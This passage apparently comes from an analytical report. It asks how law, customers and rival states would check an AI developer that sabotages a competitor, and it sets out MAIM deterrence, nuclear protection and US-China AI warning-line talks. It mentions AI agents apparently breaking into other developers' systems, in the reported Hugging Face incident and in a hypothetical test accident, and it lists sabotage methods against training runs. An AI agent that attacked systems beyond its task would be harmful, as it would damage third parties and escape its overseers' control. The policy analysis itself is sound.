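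Taking over A completely would be much harder for an American president. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Congress did authorise the government's takeover of the railways in the First World War, and it could authorise the takeover of an AI developer. The Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, which for Anthropic might be more than $1.7 trillion. A government could get most of what it wanted more cheaply by hiring A as a contractor.

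Once the campaign becomes a national project, A's own government is no longer an outside check. The remaining domestic checks are the courts, the legislators who know about the operation and the officials willing to object.

### Whether the threat of punishment would stop a leader

A fine the size of Ticketmaster's would not deter a large AI developer. If crippling B were worth $5 billion to A, and A had a 50% chance of being caught, a $10 million fine would cost A $5 million on average, a thousandth of the gain. The fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make the attack unprofitable.

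Prison deters executives better, because they cannot pass a sentence on to shareholders. They would also have to trust everyone who knew about the attack. If 20 people know, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 36%. American law protects employees who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, so a secrecy agreement would not stop them from reporting it.

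Customers can leave A without waiting for proof of a crime, as Scale AI's customers did after the Meta deal. Businesses give frontier developers their source code and private documents, so they would have good reason to leave one they believed had broken into another company. Investors might then doubt whether A could pay for the compute it had ordered.

A lead could weaken these checks. More capable agents let A carry out an attack with fewer people, and if only five people know about it, A's chance of keeping the secret rises to 77%. Customers may stay with A if no competitor sells anything as good, although with a lead of about three months, switching would rarely mean accepting a much worse product. Investigators could also need AI to understand what thousands of A's agents had done, and A might own the best system for that.

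Officials may also hesitate if they depend on A. When the government began to lift its June order, federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. Trump has said he would "only encourage AI" and rely on the Department of Justice to rein things in if necessary, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. States also have money at stake, though this didn't stop California from suing OpenAI. Investment in AI helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

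A also has to keep the attack secret for much longer than its lead lasts. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for hacking, and Britain sets no time limit for serious offences. In that time, several of the people involved may go to work for competitors, and investigators will get better models than the one that carried out the attack.

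## How other states would respond

A government can respond to a foreign attack on its leading AI developer before anyone is convicted. In November 2014, hackers working for North Korea wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, a film studio in California. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea 25 days later, and President Barack Obama ordered new sanctions within six weeks of the attack. American prosecutors did not publicly charge anyone until September 2018.

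If an AI developer attacks a foreign competitor, the competitor's government could retaliate while the attacker still has its lead. That government might retaliate against the attacker's country instead of the attacker itself, so a company could start a conflict between states without its own government's permission.

### Who answers for a company's attack

A state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules under which a state is responsible for its own agencies, for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private acts that it later adopts as its own. Control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible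 for the rebels' crimes against civilians, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they occurred.

Government contracts would therefore probably not make the United States responsible for an attack by A, but it would be responsible if it chose the target. If A works under an intelligence agency's direction to avoid prosecution at home, it makes its government responsible abroad. A government that knowingly allows an attack without directing it may also break international law. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, though states disagree about how far this applies to hacking.

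If A's state is responsible, B's state may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the law permits in order to make the other state stop. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. B's state must normally demand an end to the attack first, unless the matter is urgent. Taking A's servers offline until the attacks ended might qualify, but permanently wrecking A's models in revenge would not. B may not take countermeasures itself, because only states have that right.

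Without the UN Security Council's approval, B's state may use military force only in self-defence against an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice limited that term to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The United States, however, claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. No court has ruled on an attack on an AI developer, so the table gives estimates.

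| What A's state does to B | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Steals model weights | Espionage, which international law does not clearly forbid |
| Secretly spoils a training run | Probably illegal, though states disagree about which rule it breaks |
| Deletes weights and data | Illegal, but lawyers disagree about whether it is a use of force |
| Wrecks cooling or power equipment | A use of force, and possibly an armed attack |
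| Hits a data centre with missiles | An armed attack |

France said in 2019 that a cyberattack could count as an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage, which might cover the destruction of B's weights. Other governments put more emphasis on deaths and physical damage. Even physical damage does not always settle the question. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), the best-known study of how the law of war applies to cyberattacks, reports that its experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but not on whether it was an armed attack.

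B's government may not care much about these distinctions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, part of a private company, as an extension of American state power. An official with that view would probably blame Washington for A's attack even if Washington hadn't ordered it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

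MAIM is the idea that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance to protect their own survival. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives the state reason to disable the project before it is finished.

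They also argue that sabotage is fairly easy and that a state can start gently and do more if that fails.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading messages on the developer's systems and its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, or making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling data centres and power plants |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or the power plant that supplies it |
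| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

On this view, no state can protect a bid for dominance from attack. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can change course in flight. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. At the speeds Epoch AI measured, construction would take three to 18 years. The site would be hard to cool and expand, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A rival could also sabotage it during construction or threaten a different target.

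Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and want to make that position more stable. They recommend that states tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. To protect a site's secrets, AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether the site was following the rules. These proposals follow the example of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

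A state can use the same methods whether it is ahead or behind. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers on competition between states to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. In one of them, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a leading state might attack to preserve its advantage. But a state that is losing may be quite willing to sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy a stronger rival's. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete in any other way.

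A leading developer can lose a lot by making sabotage normal. Suppose developer A extends its lead over developer B from four months to ten by sabotaging B. If B's government then delays A by six months, A's lead is back to four months, and a third developer has gained six months on both of them. If B's government delays A by a year, B moves two months ahead of A.

### Would the threat work?

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each. Each estimate assumes that the claims above it are true.

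| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 25% chance that MAIM holds back American AI. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. If these guesses by one researcher are right, a dangerous confrontation is only somewhat less likely than the restraint MAIM is supposed to produce.

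A rival could try to hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot a very large facility, and Katzke and Futerman agree that secrecy is unlikely at the necessary scale. But satellites cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Current practice supports Vaynman and Volpe. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and its public Fable 5 have the same base model, so nobody could have told from outside the data centre which product Anthropic was training.

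It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A leader could add computing power a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that uncertainty can deter too. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also begin with small attacks to show that it was serious. But if AI progress had accelerated to a doubling every month, a few months of gradual warnings could leave China too far behind to catch up.

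Small attacks might not do enough damage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even in wars involving leading cyber powers, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect. Developers could also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. Mueller adds that the United States has so many AI companies and sites that crippling them all would take far more than a few small strikes.

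A missile strike could start a war by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that attacks a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there. They also point out that MAIM works only if every important decision-maker already believes in it. A leader who does not expect an attack has no reason to slow down, and may see the first attack as unprovoked aggression.

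Even a successful MAIM arrangement would probably be temporary. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, and developers might learn to train frontier models across many small sites, which would be harder to find and destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would not last for decades, and they hope states would use the time to agree on inspections.

### What nuclear weapons protect

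A lead in software does not remove a rival's nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side may accept more risk than the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

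AI would remove this protection only if it let a state destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might do this by helping to find submarines, which now survive by hiding in the ocean, or to locate every mobile missile launcher. They suggest it could also greatly improve missile defence, or deceive the rival about what was happening.

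Fearon doubts that any state could rely on such a system. Suppose B's country has 100 nuclear weapons and A's country has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 63%. At 99.9% per weapon, the chance is still about 10%, and it falls to 1% only at 99.99%. The true chance could be lower if one cyberattack disabled the whole force, or higher if A's planners had made a mistake that spared many weapons at once. The planners could not rehearse the attack in real conditions to check their estimate.

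B's country could also adapt by building decoys, isolating its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from other networks, or moving missile submarines into large lakes where enemy ships and submarines cannot follow. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon thinks a state facing a perfect missile shield might even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory.

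Mueller is less confident about the period before such measures are ready. A new technology could make a first strike look more promising for a while, and in a severe crisis each side might then fear that the other was about to attack. He thinks such beliefs matter more than the technical facts. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack data centres.

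Nuclear weapons protect B's country much better than they protect B itself, because no government is likely to start a nuclear war over a ruined training run, and A's government knows that. Mueller expects that some subtle or limited attacks would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, although nobody can be sure in advance where the limit is. A could damage B while staying below that limit, and B's government could do the same to A.

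### Responses short of force

B's government could hurt A in many ways without attacking anything, such as by restricting exports that A's suppliers need. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other machines. China would review exports for the most advanced chips case by case. It suspended the rules a month later as part of a trade truce. Such controls could delay A's next data centre, but A could keep using the chips it already had, and every other customer of the same factories would suffer too.

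A market ban works only if A has customers in that market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese ban would cost them little directly. An EU ban could cost them far more. Sanctions could reach further than a ban, because they can stop banks and suppliers from dealing with A. Since 2019 the EU has been able to freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks, and to bar those people from entering the EU.

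The government could also help B recover by lending it chips, paying for a new data centre or sending its own security specialists. This would shorten many of the delays A had hoped to cause. Mueller also suggests decoys, stronger defences and spare capacity in allied countries. But the defender has to pay for most of these before any attack, and the attacker can target whatever remains weakest. Companies may resist precautions that slow their work unless they believe the threat is real.

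Copying A's work may be the most attractive response. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies reach a breakthrough first and then put it to use more effectively. In that case, spying would be more useful than sabotage, which would damage the research China wanted to copy. If B is four months behind and has enough chips, a stolen copy of A's newest model could close the gap at once. Sabotage would have to stop A completely for four months to achieve the same, and would be much harder to hide.

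### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the line before the two-day summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments then issued statements confirming the line and a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI.

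The U.S. and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, but Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised another meeting by November.

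In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments expected to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the warning line as still under development.

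The governments may also lack useful information to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency that tests AI, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. China's government has more power over its companies but divides AI supervision among several agencies.

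A warning line between Washington and Beijing would help most after an accident. If A's agents broke into a Chinese developer during a test, Washington could explain the mistake before Beijing decided that the attack was deliberate. But Washington could do this only after A realized its agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely culprits in the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. A government hiding a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, so Beijing would probably want to see A's records before believing the explanation.

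### How a leader could reassure others

A leading state could try to make attacks on its AI projects less likely by convincing other states that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They consider this one option among several and do not claim it is the best.

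Such a promise is hard to believe because the United States would have to keep it after becoming much more powerful. Penalties that seem large today might then seem trivial, and a different president might want different things. An expensive gesture of goodwill doesn't solve the problem. If the gesture costs $50 billion and prevents an attack on American data centres, a peaceful government might pay for it, but so would an aggressive one that expected to gain trillions from dominating its rivals later. Those rivals therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of government they face.

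The United States might do better to back its promise not to attack other states with a deposit that it would lose only if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country outside US control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another state. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than the attack, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest consider the idea speculative and very unlikely to win American support today.

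Other proposals are less drastic. Developers could train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could demand fuller reports on covert action and a larger role in decisions to use force. Each step would probably be too weak alone, but several together might reassure rivals who were already unsure whether AI could deliver dominance or whether the United States would abuse it.

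The United States could keep its promise to respect China's survival as a state and still cripple B, a Chinese AI developer, so Beijing would probably want a separate commitment covering its companies. Mueller warns that when a government's words and actions conflict, others usually believe the actions. If China discovered that Americans had secretly sabotaged B, it would have good reason to doubt every other assurance from Washington.
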